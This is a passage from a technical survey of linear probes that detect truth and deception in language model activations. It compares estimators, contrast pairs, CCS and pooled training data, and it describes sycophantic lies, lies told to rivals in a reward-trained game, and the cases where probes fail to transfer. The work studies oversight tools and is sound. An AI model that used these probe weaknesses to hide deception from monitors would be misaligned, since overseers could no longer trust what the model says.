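The choice of estimator can determine whether a researcher finds a signal. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from a developer and a user, and tried to predict from its activations which instruction it would follow. At its best layer, difference in means had a balanced accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for discriminant analysis. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the wording styles and which side gave which instruction reached 0.80, so with difference in means alone, the activations would have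 seemed to add almost nothing.

The methods also produced very different directions. The absolute cosine between two directions is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they lie on the same line. Averaged over layers, it was 0.02 between difference in means and discriminant analysis, 0.07 between difference in means and logistic regression, and 0.30 between logistic regression and discriminant analysis.

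A small cosine doesn't necessarily mean that two probes detect different things. Ying and colleagues point out that activations vary mostly along a few directions, fewer than 100 in the 8,192-dimensional activations they studied. Two probes can have very different weights in the remaining dimensions and still give similar scores, because the activations barely vary there. They therefore use a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data:

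cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A·Σ_test w_B) / √((w_A·Σ_test w_A)(w_B·Σ_test w_B))

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC when one probe came from the training domain and the other from the test domain, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is less surprising than it looks, because a probe fitted to the test domain almost reproduces the labels there, so correlation with its scores is nearly the same as correlation with the labels. Computing the correlation also requires labels from the test domain, so it can explain a failure of transfer but can't be used to predict one in a domain without labels.

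### Which estimator transfers best

A method that does better within one dataset may not do better on others. Marks and Tegmark applied the covariance correction only when they tested a probe on held-out statements from its training dataset, and used plain difference in means on other datasets. Marks has also said that discriminant analysis improved results on the training distribution but generalised worse than difference in means.

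The two-number example shows how this can happen. Discriminant analysis finds the direction (1.1, −1) when z is independent of truth. If a new context adds an unrelated feature that pushes activations along (1, −1) with variance 1, the tilt that avoided z amplifies this feature. The AUROC of discriminant analysis falls from 0.999 to 0.76, while that of difference in means falls only from 0.91 to 0.84. A covariance correction helps when the new context has interference similar to that in the old one, but can hurt otherwise.

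In Marks and Tegmark's transfer tests, difference in means did worse than logistic regression on LLaMA-2-7B but about as well on the 13B and 70B models. Bao and colleagues found a similar trend in their negation test, which compared four kinds of probe: difference in means, logistic regression, a support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between the classes) and a small neural network. The differences between the four were negligible for Llama-2-13B-Chat and the more capable models they tested.

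The small differences fit their view that the model matters more than the probe, but training only on affirmative statements may partly explain them. If the feature that reverses under negation hardly varies within a class, all four methods will include it in the directions they compute, and they will succeed or fail together. Their result is weaker evidence about training sets in which such features vary independently of truth, where the estimators could differ more.

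Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) found a similar result for medical exam questions in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They trained probes to recognise correct answers in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Difference in means matched logistic regression, and a small neural network did not do meaningfully better. Changing the data had a much larger effect than changing the type of probe. The logistic regression probe's AUROC fell by about 0.10 when the same kind of question was written in a different style, and by 0.21 on questions from another medical exam.

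Unlike Marks and Tegmark, Ying and colleagues chose logistic regression. They compared it with difference in means and discriminant analysis on Llama-3.3-70B by how well each transferred between kinds of truth, such as facts about the world and facts within fiction. Their procedure favored logistic regression, because they used it to choose the five best layers and then compared the estimators only on those layers. They also averaged activations over all the tokens of a statement, whereas Marks and Tegmark used a single token. The two choices therefore don't directly contradict each other, and neither establishes a best estimator for every setting.

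The strength of the penalty can also change conclusions. Ying and colleagues report that chat training makes the directions for sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user, less similar to the directions for other falsehoods. In two pairs of Qwen models, they found this effect only with a penalty 10,000 times stronger than in their main experiments.

A direction computed from text by one writer can perform no better than chance on text by another. Lee, Seo and Lim computed a difference in means from responses they had supplied and applied it to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written itself. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly below chance. The difference in means computed from the model's own answers was nearly orthogonal to the original one (cosine −0.095). Penalised logistic regression had reached an AUROC of 0.943 on the supplied responses, so good performance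 on those responses does not rule out that the difference-in-means direction will fail on the model's own answers.

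## Contrast pairs and averaging over contexts

No estimator can separate truth from a feature that accompanies it in every training example, so researchers also design the examples to isolate the concept. They write pairs of examples that differ only in the concept, so that subtracting one example's activations from the other's cancels whatever the two share. They also average over many contexts to reduce the effect of whatever varies between them.

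### What subtraction cancels

Take the contrast pair "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". In the additive model, the difference between the two activations is

h_true − h_false = 2(g + s_c) + (r_true − r_false)

As in any difference in means, the context mean cancels and s_c remains. Within a pair, the part of the remainder that comes from the shared subject, the Sun, also cancels. The effect of the words "star" and "planet" doesn't, but these words change from pair to pair, so their effects roughly average out.

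The average of these differences is the same vector as the difference in means over the same sentences. Pairing is useful because it guarantees that the true and false sentences cover the same subjects, so a chance imbalance in subjects can't affect the direction.

Things are less simple when the same two words distinguish the members of every pair. Many studies take a yes–no question and append "yes" to one copy and "no" to the other. Let t_c be the difference that the answer word itself makes in context c, and let y be +1 if "yes" is correct and −1 if "no" is. Then

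h_yes − h_no = t_c + 2y(g + s_c) + remainder

What survives averaging depends on the order of subtraction and on how often each answer is correct.

| Subtraction | Correct answers | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" minus "no" | Half "yes", half "no" | t_c |
| True minus false | Half "yes", half "no" | 2(g + s_c) |
| True minus false | Always "yes" | t_c + 2(g + s_c) |

In the last row, the answer word is a perfect confound, and pairing does nothing to remove it.

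### How fast averaging works

Suppose g has length 1 and each context has a specific component of length 2, at right angles to g and to all the other specific components. Independent random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions come close to meeting this condition. The average effect over K contexts is

g + (s₁ + … + s_K)/K

The second term has length 2/√K, so the cosine between the average and g is 1/√(1 + 4/K). The table gives this cosine and the AUROC in a new context with its own specific component, assuming normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The last two columns are for a case where the specific components share a mean.

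| Contexts, K | Cosine with g | AUROC, new context | Cosine with g, shared mean | AUROC, new context where the shared mean reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

K is the number of contexts, not the number of examples, so ten thousand sentences from one context still give a cosine of 0.45. Even g would reach an AUROC of only 0.92, as in the earlier case with the same lengths.

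In the last two columns, each specific component still has length 2 but includes a vector b shared by all the averaged contexts, which has length 1 and is at right angles to g. Averaging shrinks only the parts that differ between contexts, so the result approaches g + b and the cosine levels off at 0.71. In a new context where b has the opposite sign, the contributions of g and b to the score cancel, and the probe performs at chance no matter how many contexts were averaged.

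By the earlier convention, the context-specific components average to zero over all the contexts in which the direction should work. If the sampled contexts share a specific component b, they are therefore an unrepresentative sample of that set. For example, the sample might cover a hundred topics but only in affirmative sentences, and b would be the component that reverses under negation. Adding more topics would not reduce b in the average unless some of the statements were negated.

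### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied paired averaging to seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (willingness to let humans correct or change the model). Each pair consists of two copies of a multiple-choice question with options A and B. The first copy ends with the letter of the option that shows the behaviour, and the second ends with the other letter. The researchers subtract the second copy's activations at the answer letter from the first's, average the differences over 290 to 1,000 pairs, and add a multiple of the result to the model's activations at every position after the user's prompt.

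The letters have the same role here as "yes" and "no". In plots, the activations always separated by letter, but they began to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way through the layers. Averaging removes the letter's effect only if each letter marks the behaviour equally often.

Panickssery and colleagues argue that varying only the answer cancels "other confounding variables". Subtraction cancels variables that the two members of a pair share, but not those that come with the behaviour. In their sample question about hiding plagiarism, the refusing option also gives moral advice. If most refusing options do, the subtraction will leave a direction for moral advice along with the one for refusal.

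All the pairs also share a format, so anything specific to multiple-choice questions acts like b. Free-text answers provide a test of whether the vector also works outside that format. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B Chat when the researchers subtracted the vector, made no change, or added it. The multiple-choice figures are the average probability of the answer showing the behaviour, and the free-text figures are GPT-4's ratings out of 10.

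| Behaviour | Multiple choice: subtract, none, add | Free text: subtract, none, add |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.20, 0.64, 0.91 | 2.30, 2.82, 4.70 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.40, 0.75, 0.73 | 0.20, 1.65, 4.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54, 0.69, 0.62 | 0.26, 0.58, 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42, 0.74, 0.89 | 4.60, 4.62, 4.62 |

The corrigibility vector worked in both formats, so it can't be only about choosing letters. The refusal vector had a large effect on the letters and almost none on free text. This is consistent with much of the refusal vector being specific to the format, but a larger multiple of the vector might still have changed the free text.

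Subtraction also discards the context mean, and with it any information about how strongly the model already shows the behaviour. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation of the method, because adding the same vector can leave the model at different levels of refusal in different contexts.

### Contrast-consistent search

Averaging true-minus-false differences requires knowing which member of each pair is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed CCS, the method that Levinstein and Herrmann later rebuilt, to do without this knowledge. The method has five steps:

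1. Write each question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the activation at the last token of each text.
3. Subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and the average "no" activation from every "no" activation.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no", by minimising [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)² averaged over the questions.
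5. Answer "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

Assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything would satisfy the first term of the objective, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0.

Subtracting each group's own average in step 3 removes the average effect of the answer word. A linear probe then gives the two groups the same average score before the scores are converted to probabilities, so it can't satisfy the objective by labeling every "yes" true and every "no" false. In the additive model, with a single context, the difference between the members of a pair is then 2y(g + s_c) plus the remainder.

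Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks including sentiment, topic and story completion. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for logistic regression trained on labels and 67.2% for choosing the answer the model gave the higher probability, after correcting for bias towards one answer. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1.

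In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They first presented this result as evidence that a model can output falsehoods while its activations still contain the truth. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the output, so they concede that accuracy may have fallen simply because the prefix was unusual text.

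CCS probes also did well on datasets they weren't trained on. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. But this figure can't rule out the reversals found with negated statements. The CCS objective doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true", and Burns and colleagues took the better of the two labellings for each test set, so a perfectly inverted probe would have scored 100%.

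Training CCS on all the datasets together raised average accuracy by only 0.3 points, so more contexts added little for most models. Taking the leading principal component of the centred differences, with no consistency objective, gave 70.1% accuracy. The contrast pairs and the centring therefore seem to account for most of the method's success.

### Why consistency does not single out knowledge

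Burns and colleagues motivated their objective by arguing that few features other than truth would be consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the objective accepts any yes–no feature of the questions. Let f be such a feature, with a value of 0 or 1 for each question, for example whether the question contains the letter q. Define a probe with p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f. The first term of the objective is then

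[f − (1 − (1 − f))]² = 0

and the second is min(f, 1 − f)² = 0. The probe has a perfect loss, and its answer to every question is f.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any set of questions, replacing both probabilities with 1 minus their value flips the answers but leaves the loss unchanged. This holds if the confidence term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, as it does in a corrected version that Farquhar and colleagues use. Any set of answers can therefore have the same loss as a given probe.

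The theorems don't guarantee that a linear probe on real activations can represent such a feature, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to the text. In the simplest experiment, they asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The unsupervised methods identified the sentiment well without these words, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. The leading principal component then separated "Banana" from "Shed", as did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points. Logistic regression with labels still worked, so the activations still encoded the sentiment.

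In a more natural version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that features for other people's beliefs will be a lasting problem, because those beliefs are also consistent under negation and a model needs such features to predict what people write. They also give a more mundane explanation, which is that the direction may only track whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt.

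In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion but gave examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, deliberately misclassified texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies while classifying texts on other topics well. The other unsupervised methods mostly still gave the right answer.

### Normalising within clusters

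Each pair has "Banana" in both members or in neither, so the word should cancel. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why it doesn't: a model may represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana", as directions of their own. In the notation used here, the effect of the answer word, t_c, differs between the "Banana" context and the "Shed" context. Subtracting one average for the whole dataset leaves

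(t_c − t̄) + 2y(g + s_c) + remainder

where t̄ is the average of t_c over the two contexts. The first term has one value for "Banana" and the opposite value for "Shed". If it is longer than the truth term, the leading principal component will follow it, and a CCS probe can satisfy its objective with it.

Laurito and colleagues find the contexts automatically and centre each one separately. They average the two activations of each pair, group the averages with a clustering algorithm, and then normalise the activations for the two answers separately within each cluster. The truth term has opposite signs in the two activations, so it cancels from the average and can't influence the clusters. They note that this is an assumption about real activations, which seems to hold in practice.

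The table gives their accuracies for Mistral-7B. The last two rows use a dataset of claims that includes common misconceptions, with either a plain prompt or one that attributes the answers to a careful Professor Smith.

| Test | Principal component | With clusters | CCS | With clusters | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
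| Claims, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Claims, professor prompt | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Laurito and colleagues used the clusters only in training and normalised the test set as a whole, so the gains on random words come from learning a better direction. Clustering did not reduce the effect of the professor prompt, where there was no distracting feature to remove.

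They also found that the problem Farquhar and colleagues reported was milder than described. With Mistral-7B, few CCS probes followed Alice's stated opinion, although most still failed to identify the sentiment. The result of the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice did not replicate on any of three models.

Centring by cluster removes t_c but leaves 2y(g + s_c), so it can't separate the general part of truth, g, from the cluster-specific part, s_c. The same remainder appears in Laurito and colleagues' derivation as a term for how truth combines with the distracting feature.

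### Testing a probe on opposed statements

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) keeps the CCS objective and adds a check on the trained probe. The check pairs a harmful statement with a safe counterpart, often its negation, and appends "Yes" and "No" to each. A coherent probe that accepts the safe statement should reject the harmful one.

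Write p⁺ and p⁻ for the probe's outputs on the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and q⁺ and q⁻ for those on the harmful one. The contradiction index is

p⁺q⁺ + p⁻q⁻

which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The second measure, polar consistency, is half of (p⁺ − q⁻)² + (p⁻ − q⁺)², with a minus sign if "Yes" and "No" give opposite preferences between the statements. It should be close to zero. It is also zero for a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, but such a probe has a contradiction index of 0.5, whereas a confident and coherent one is close to 0.

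Sadiekh and colleagues applied the measures to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, the replacement changed polar consistency by 0.27 and the contradiction index by 0.32 on average. Switching between negated and reworded pairs changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. A simple detector for "not" can't explain the results, because the word appears in about half of the safe statements and half of the harmful ones.

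The measures don't repair CCS, and Sadiekh and colleagues say that better probing was not their aim. A probe that scores harmful statements much higher than safe ones gets almost the same values on these measures as a probe that does the reverse. Farquhar and colleagues' argument also applies here, because any feature with opposite values in the two statements, such as a hostile tone, would pass the check even if it were unrelated to truth.

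### The leading singular vector

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, uses pairs like the one about the Sun, in which both sentences are affirmative and differ by one content word. The method stacks the true-minus-false differences as the rows of a matrix D and takes its leading right singular vector, which is the unit vector v that maximises the sum of (v·d)² over the differences d. Because each term is squared, reversing the sign of any difference leaves the sum unchanged. Each pair must therefore contain one true and one false sentence, but the method needs labels for which is which only to choose the overall sign of v at the end.

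Vicidomini reads the activation at the full stop, which is the same token in both sentences. Without the full stop, the last token was the word that differed, and the direction's AUROC before the first layer averaged 0.534 across six models. With the full stop, it was exactly 0.5.

On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the direction reached an AUROC of 0.938 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.989 for logistic regression on the full activation. Vicidomini then tested 14 models with at most about 3 billion parameters on 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure facts. The single direction's AUROC ranged from 0.616 to 0.876, and logistic regression's ranged from 0.644 to 0.903.

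Vicidomini argues that, within a family of models, the gap between the two methods narrows as knowledge of the facts increases. The Llama results fit this pattern, but in both the Gemma and Granite families, the model with more knowledge of the facts had the larger gap.

The singular vector and the average can disagree completely when the pairs come from different contexts. Suppose half of the differences are 2(g + s), from affirmative pairs, and half are 2(g − s), from negated ones. The average is 2g. The singular vector depends instead on

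(g + s)(g + s)ᵀ + (g − s)(g − s)ᵀ = 2ggᵀ + 2ssᵀ

If g and s are at right angles, the leading singular vector of mixed affirmative and negated pairs points along whichever is longer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine of −0.415. If those two directions are equally long, s is about 1.6 times as long as g, so the leading singular vector should point along s. Its cosine was 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction t_P and only 0.157 with the general direction t_G. On negated statements, a direction from affirmative pairs had an AUROC of 0.079, while t_G, which averages the affirmative and negated directions, had an AUROC of 0.954.

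Mixing topics can cause the same problem. In an earlier analysis without the full stop, Vicidomini pooled eight kinds of fact, and the leading vector in a Qwen model had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction for just one kind, facts about which continent a place is on. That direction pointed against the directions for facts about languages. Squaring gives extra weight to large differences, so one category whose differences are large and similar can dominate the leading vector.

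Vicidomini also computed a separate direction for each of 33 kinds of fact and compared the pattern of cosines among them across models. The patterns were positively correlated for all 91 pairs of models, with an average correlation of 0.80 after correcting for measurement noise. If the context-specific components were independent and random, as in the averaging example, the pattern would not recur across models. Related kinds of fact probably share part of their context-specific components. If so, averaging over many similar topics removes less of this variation than the 4/K formula predicts.

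## Training on varied and opposed datasets

To remove a component that reverses under negation, a researcher needs training data in which that component has the opposite sign. Some researchers add this data by writing the opposite of each statement. Others pool many dissimilar datasets, so that few confounds are likely to keep the same sign in all of them.

### How a change of sign removes a confound

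Suppose again that truth moves activations by g + s in affirmative statements and by g − s in negated ones, with g and s at right angles. If a fraction p of the training statements are negated, and half of each group is true, the difference in means points along

g + (1 − 2p)s

The component s has full weight when p is 0 and disappears when p is one half. On negated statements, this direction raises the score of a true statement by G² − (1 − 2p)S². If s is twice as long as g, more than 37.5% of the training statements must therefore be negated for the probe to score true negated statements above false ones. If g is longer than s, the probe does this even when no training statements are negated.

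Discriminant analysis needs fewer negated statements. When the training set contains both affirmative and negated statements, s varies among statements with the same label, so discriminant analysis gives it less weight. The table shows AUROCs for G = 1 and S = 2, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction.

| Negated share of training data | Difference in means: affirmative, negated | Discriminant analysis: affirmative, negated |
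|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.999, 0.03 | 0.999, 0.03 |
| 3% | 0.999, 0.03 | 0.999, 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.999, 0.16 | 0.98, 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.99, 0.60 | 0.95, 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.92 |

Even after Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, only about 3% of their training data was negated, which in this example is hardly better than none. With equal shares of affirmative and negated statements, however, both estimators do worse on affirmative statements than a probe trained only on those, because s is a useful cue for affirmative statements.

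The formula also assumes that half the statements in each group are true. If one dataset has mostly true statements and another mostly false ones, the difference between their context means becomes part of the direction, and the probe partly learns to recognise which dataset a statement came from. Bürger and colleagues guard against this by subtracting each dataset's average activation from its activations.

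Mixing training sets does not remove a confound that has the same sign in all of them. Jayabahu built a game that shows both a case where the confound remains and one where it is removed. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally but flip for a rival. With allies, the true bit and the correct answer in the game are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally prompts could learn to detect either one.

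In a Gemma-2-9B model trained by reward to play this game, a probe fitted only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, because it was detecting the called-for answer almost perfectly. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, some of them from rival trials, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels. But it shows that the true bit was still readable on the trials where the first probe failed.

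### Why topics should have equal weight

Bürger and colleagues found that true and false statements about cities remained linearly separable even after they removed both t_G and t_P from the activations. They took this as a sign of topic-specific confounds, which are features that correlate with truth only within one topic. To limit the influence of these features, they trained on equal numbers of statements from each topic.

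Their six affirmative datasets range from 164 statements about animals to 1,496 about cities. If they used every statement, cities would contribute 47% of the average effect, compared with 17% when all topics count equally. When the topic-specific components are equally long and at right angles, an average over topics with shares w₁, w₂, … is as close to g as a balanced average over

1/(w₁² + w₂² + …)

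topics. For these six datasets, that comes to 3.5. Using all 3,167 statements would therefore give a less general direction than using 164 from each topic, provided that 164 are enough to average out the noise.

### Adding opposites

Marks and Tegmark tested the effect of adding opposite statements to a probe's training data. They trained probes on statements about cities, with and without the negated versions, and on "larger than" comparisons, with and without "smaller than" ones. In both cases, adding the opposites raised average accuracy on the paper's other datasets.

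The gain from adding negated city statements came largely from one test set, negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, so much of the benefit was limited to other sentences with "not". The gain from adding "smaller than" comparisons is more interesting because they don't contain "not" and look nothing like most of the test statements. Adding them makes "the first number is larger" useless as a cue for truth, so the direction puts more weight on features that also work for other kinds of statements.

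Probes transferred better on larger models. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-two". On LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, these probes separated correct translations of Spanish words from incorrect ones with more than 95% accuracy, whether they used difference in means, logistic regression or CCS. Difference in means was an exception on the 70B model, where it did poorly when trained on statements about cities and their negations but well when trained on number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this.

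### Pooling many datasets

Writing opposed datasets works only if the researcher knows which feature to reverse. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, including reading comprehension, sentiment analysis and fact checking. Each text contains a correct or incorrect answer that the researchers supplied, so the labels describe the correctness of that answer, not of the model's own answers.

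They trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested on the other eight, which came from the remaining three tasks: short factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion. Their probes used the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. They kept the one or two most accurate heads for each training dataset and joined the outputs into one long vector, so their direction doesn't lie in the activations of any single layer. Probes on attention heads were at least 3 points more accurate than probes on ordinary layer activations.

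For comparison, they also trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On held-out TruthfulQA questions, logistic regression was 82.3% accurate and difference in means was 77.1% accurate. The table gives average accuracy on the eight test datasets for LLaMA-2-7B-chat. The last column gives the model's accuracy when asked whether each answer is correct. This accuracy varies because the prompts included examples from different datasets.

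| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference in means | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% | 63.3% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| Those, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% | 66.1% |
| All datasets, including the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% | 68.7% |

Training on 41 datasets instead of one raised accuracy by 15 points for logistic regression and 20 for difference in means. Accuracy also generally rose as Liu and colleagues increased the number of training tasks from one to 14. The number of examples per dataset mattered far less, as the averaging calculation predicts. Ten did about as well as 800, though the ten do not include the 100 labelled examples per dataset that Liu and colleagues set aside for choosing attention heads.

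Adding the test dataset to the training data helped logistic regression much more than difference in means. Difference in means averages over all the datasets, so adding one barely changes it, while logistic regression can use a cue specific to the new dataset without doing much worse on the others. On XSum, a news summarisation dataset, logistic regression rose from 64.0% without any summarisation data to 90.2% with XSum's own training examples. Most of the 90.2% result's margin over chance therefore depended on examples from XSum. More variety could also hurt, as when adding the other summarisation dataset lowered difference in means on XSum from 75.8% to 67.7%.

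One confound may have correlated with falsehood in the same direction across many of these datasets. GPT-4 wrote the false answers or summaries for four of the eight test datasets and for some of the training datasets, so a probe could have learned to detect GPT-4's style. Style can't fully explain the results, because difference in means was also 82.6% accurate on SciQ, a science dataset whose wrong answers came from its own multiple-choice options. Training on SciQ itself would have raised that accuracy by only one percentage point.

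In the same experiment, difference in means was 77.1% accurate on Mistral-7B and 73.9% on LLaMA-2-13B-chat. Asking LLaMA-2-13B-chat directly was 72.7% accurate, so the probe added little there. Liu and colleagues say their results support the hypothesis that a universal boundary between true and false exists. An accuracy of 70 to 77%, where guessing gives 50%, supports a component that many tasks share, but it is well below what a reliable detector would need. Some of the errors come from questions the model can't answer.

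### Which kinds of variety help

Variety within a single dataset can also help. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on word definitions transferred better than probes trained on city locations, probably because the definitions covered many topics.

But varying the training data helps little if the features varied have little effect on the probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested deception probes in Gemma 2 9B, after training them on different kinds of facts and sentence structures. The kind of fact and the sentence structure explained only 2.5% of the variance in the probes' performance, while the pair of honest and deceptive instructions used to produce the training data explained 70.6%, according to Jayabahu. Adding more kinds of facts would not have removed any confounds in the instructions.

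### What joint training proves

Ying and colleagues used pooling to ask whether a general direction exists at all. They had five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They added two kinds of lie, on which probes trained on other kinds of truth largely failed:

- **Sycophantic lies.** The model first answers a science question alone. It then sees the question again with a biography of an expert user who prefers a different answer, and switches to that answer.
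- **Expectation-inverted lies.** The user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement now counts as a lie, because it goes against what the user expects.

Ying and colleagues found that a single logistic regression probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each domain as the best probe trained on one domain. The first direction they extracted this way from Llama-3.3-70B had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a benchmark of lies about insider trading. They conclude that poor transfer between two domains doesn't rule out a direction that works in both.

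This conclusion is sound, but the direction may not represent literal truth. In the expectation-inverted data, the relation between literal truth and the label is the reverse of that in ordinary factual statements. Joint training therefore penalises reliance on literal truth, just as adding negated statements penalises reliance on association. A linear probe that succeeds on both datasets must use something besides literal truth.

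The test also used five-fold cross-validation, which holds out examples but not domains. Success on new examples from the training domains shows that one direction fits those domains, but not that they have anything in common.

To see why, suppose that truth has an effect of length 4 in each of seven domains, and that the seven effects are at right angles to one another. The direction of their sum has the same positive dot product with each effect, so it separates true from false in all seven domains. A space with thousands of dimensions has plenty of room for such unrelated effects. The table compares this case with one where the effects have the same length but share a component of length 2, again with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1.

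| Effects in the seven domains | AUROC, new examples from the seven | AUROC, an eighth domain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Shared component of length 2 | >0.999 | 0.99 |

Cross-validation barely distinguishes the two cases, but an eighth domain separates them completely. Ying and colleagues say their joint direction may be a sum of domain-specific ones. Their five kinds of truth probably share a component, since probes trained on one transferred well to the others. Joint training alone can't show whether the two kinds of lie also share one.

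### Leaving a domain out

The appropriate test is to train on every domain except one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each has been the test domain. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) takes this test from research on domain generalisation and applies it to classifiers of malicious prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time. The name "leave-one-out" can mislead, because *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) and *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) use it for training on one dataset and testing on all the others. Results from that setup don't measure the effect of varied training.

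The results depend heavily on what the researcher leaves out of the training data. Bürger and colleagues left out one topic at a time and trained on affirmative and negated statements about the others. Logistic regression was 94.5% accurate on the omitted topic, compared with 93.9% for their own method, which models polarity explicitly, and 82.3% for CCS. With opposed and balanced data, an ordinary probe was therefore enough for a new topic, as long as the sentence forms had appeared in training.

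Generalizing to a task left out of training entirely is harder. Liu and colleagues' accuracy of about 70% came from a test of this kind. Azizian and colleagues cite earlier hallucination probes that failed on a third task after training on two, and their own probes trained on mixtures of tasks also failed. On Ying and colleagues' sycophantic lies, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of only 0.62 in the chat version of Llama-70B and 0.59 in that of Llama-8B. Ying and colleagues advise training on data that is as diverse as possible, without assuming that it covers every kind of deception.

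Jayabahu's game shows the same contrast within a single experiment. In one version, the model must work out the secret bit by comparing two quantities. A probe fitted on two wordings of this problem had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on two other wordings. But when Jayabahu applied a probe from the version where the prompt states the bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282. The original training data included both allies and rivals, which removed one confound but did not make the direction general across tasks.

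Even with many training datasets, a probe's accuracy on a new one can be hard to predict. *Latent Undertow* (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to train five kinds of probe on 28 datasets and test them on a 29th. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation. Some of this spread comes from the fixed threshold rather than the direction. Only seven of the 29 datasets contained both classes, and in the other 22, a shift in the context mean alone could change accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

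## Separating truth from sentence polarity

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels the component that reverses under negation, but it doesn't show how large that component is or what it represents. Bürger and colleagues estimate the component directly, using a regression on separate truth and polarity labels for each statement.

Bürger and colleagues used training statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, with affirmative statements and versions with "not" for each topic. They ran the statements through LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and recorded the activation at the final full stop. They used layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class.

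### The regression

For statement j in dataset i, the regression is

a_ij ≈ μ_i + τ_ij t_G + τ_ij p_i t_P

- a_ij is the statement's activation.
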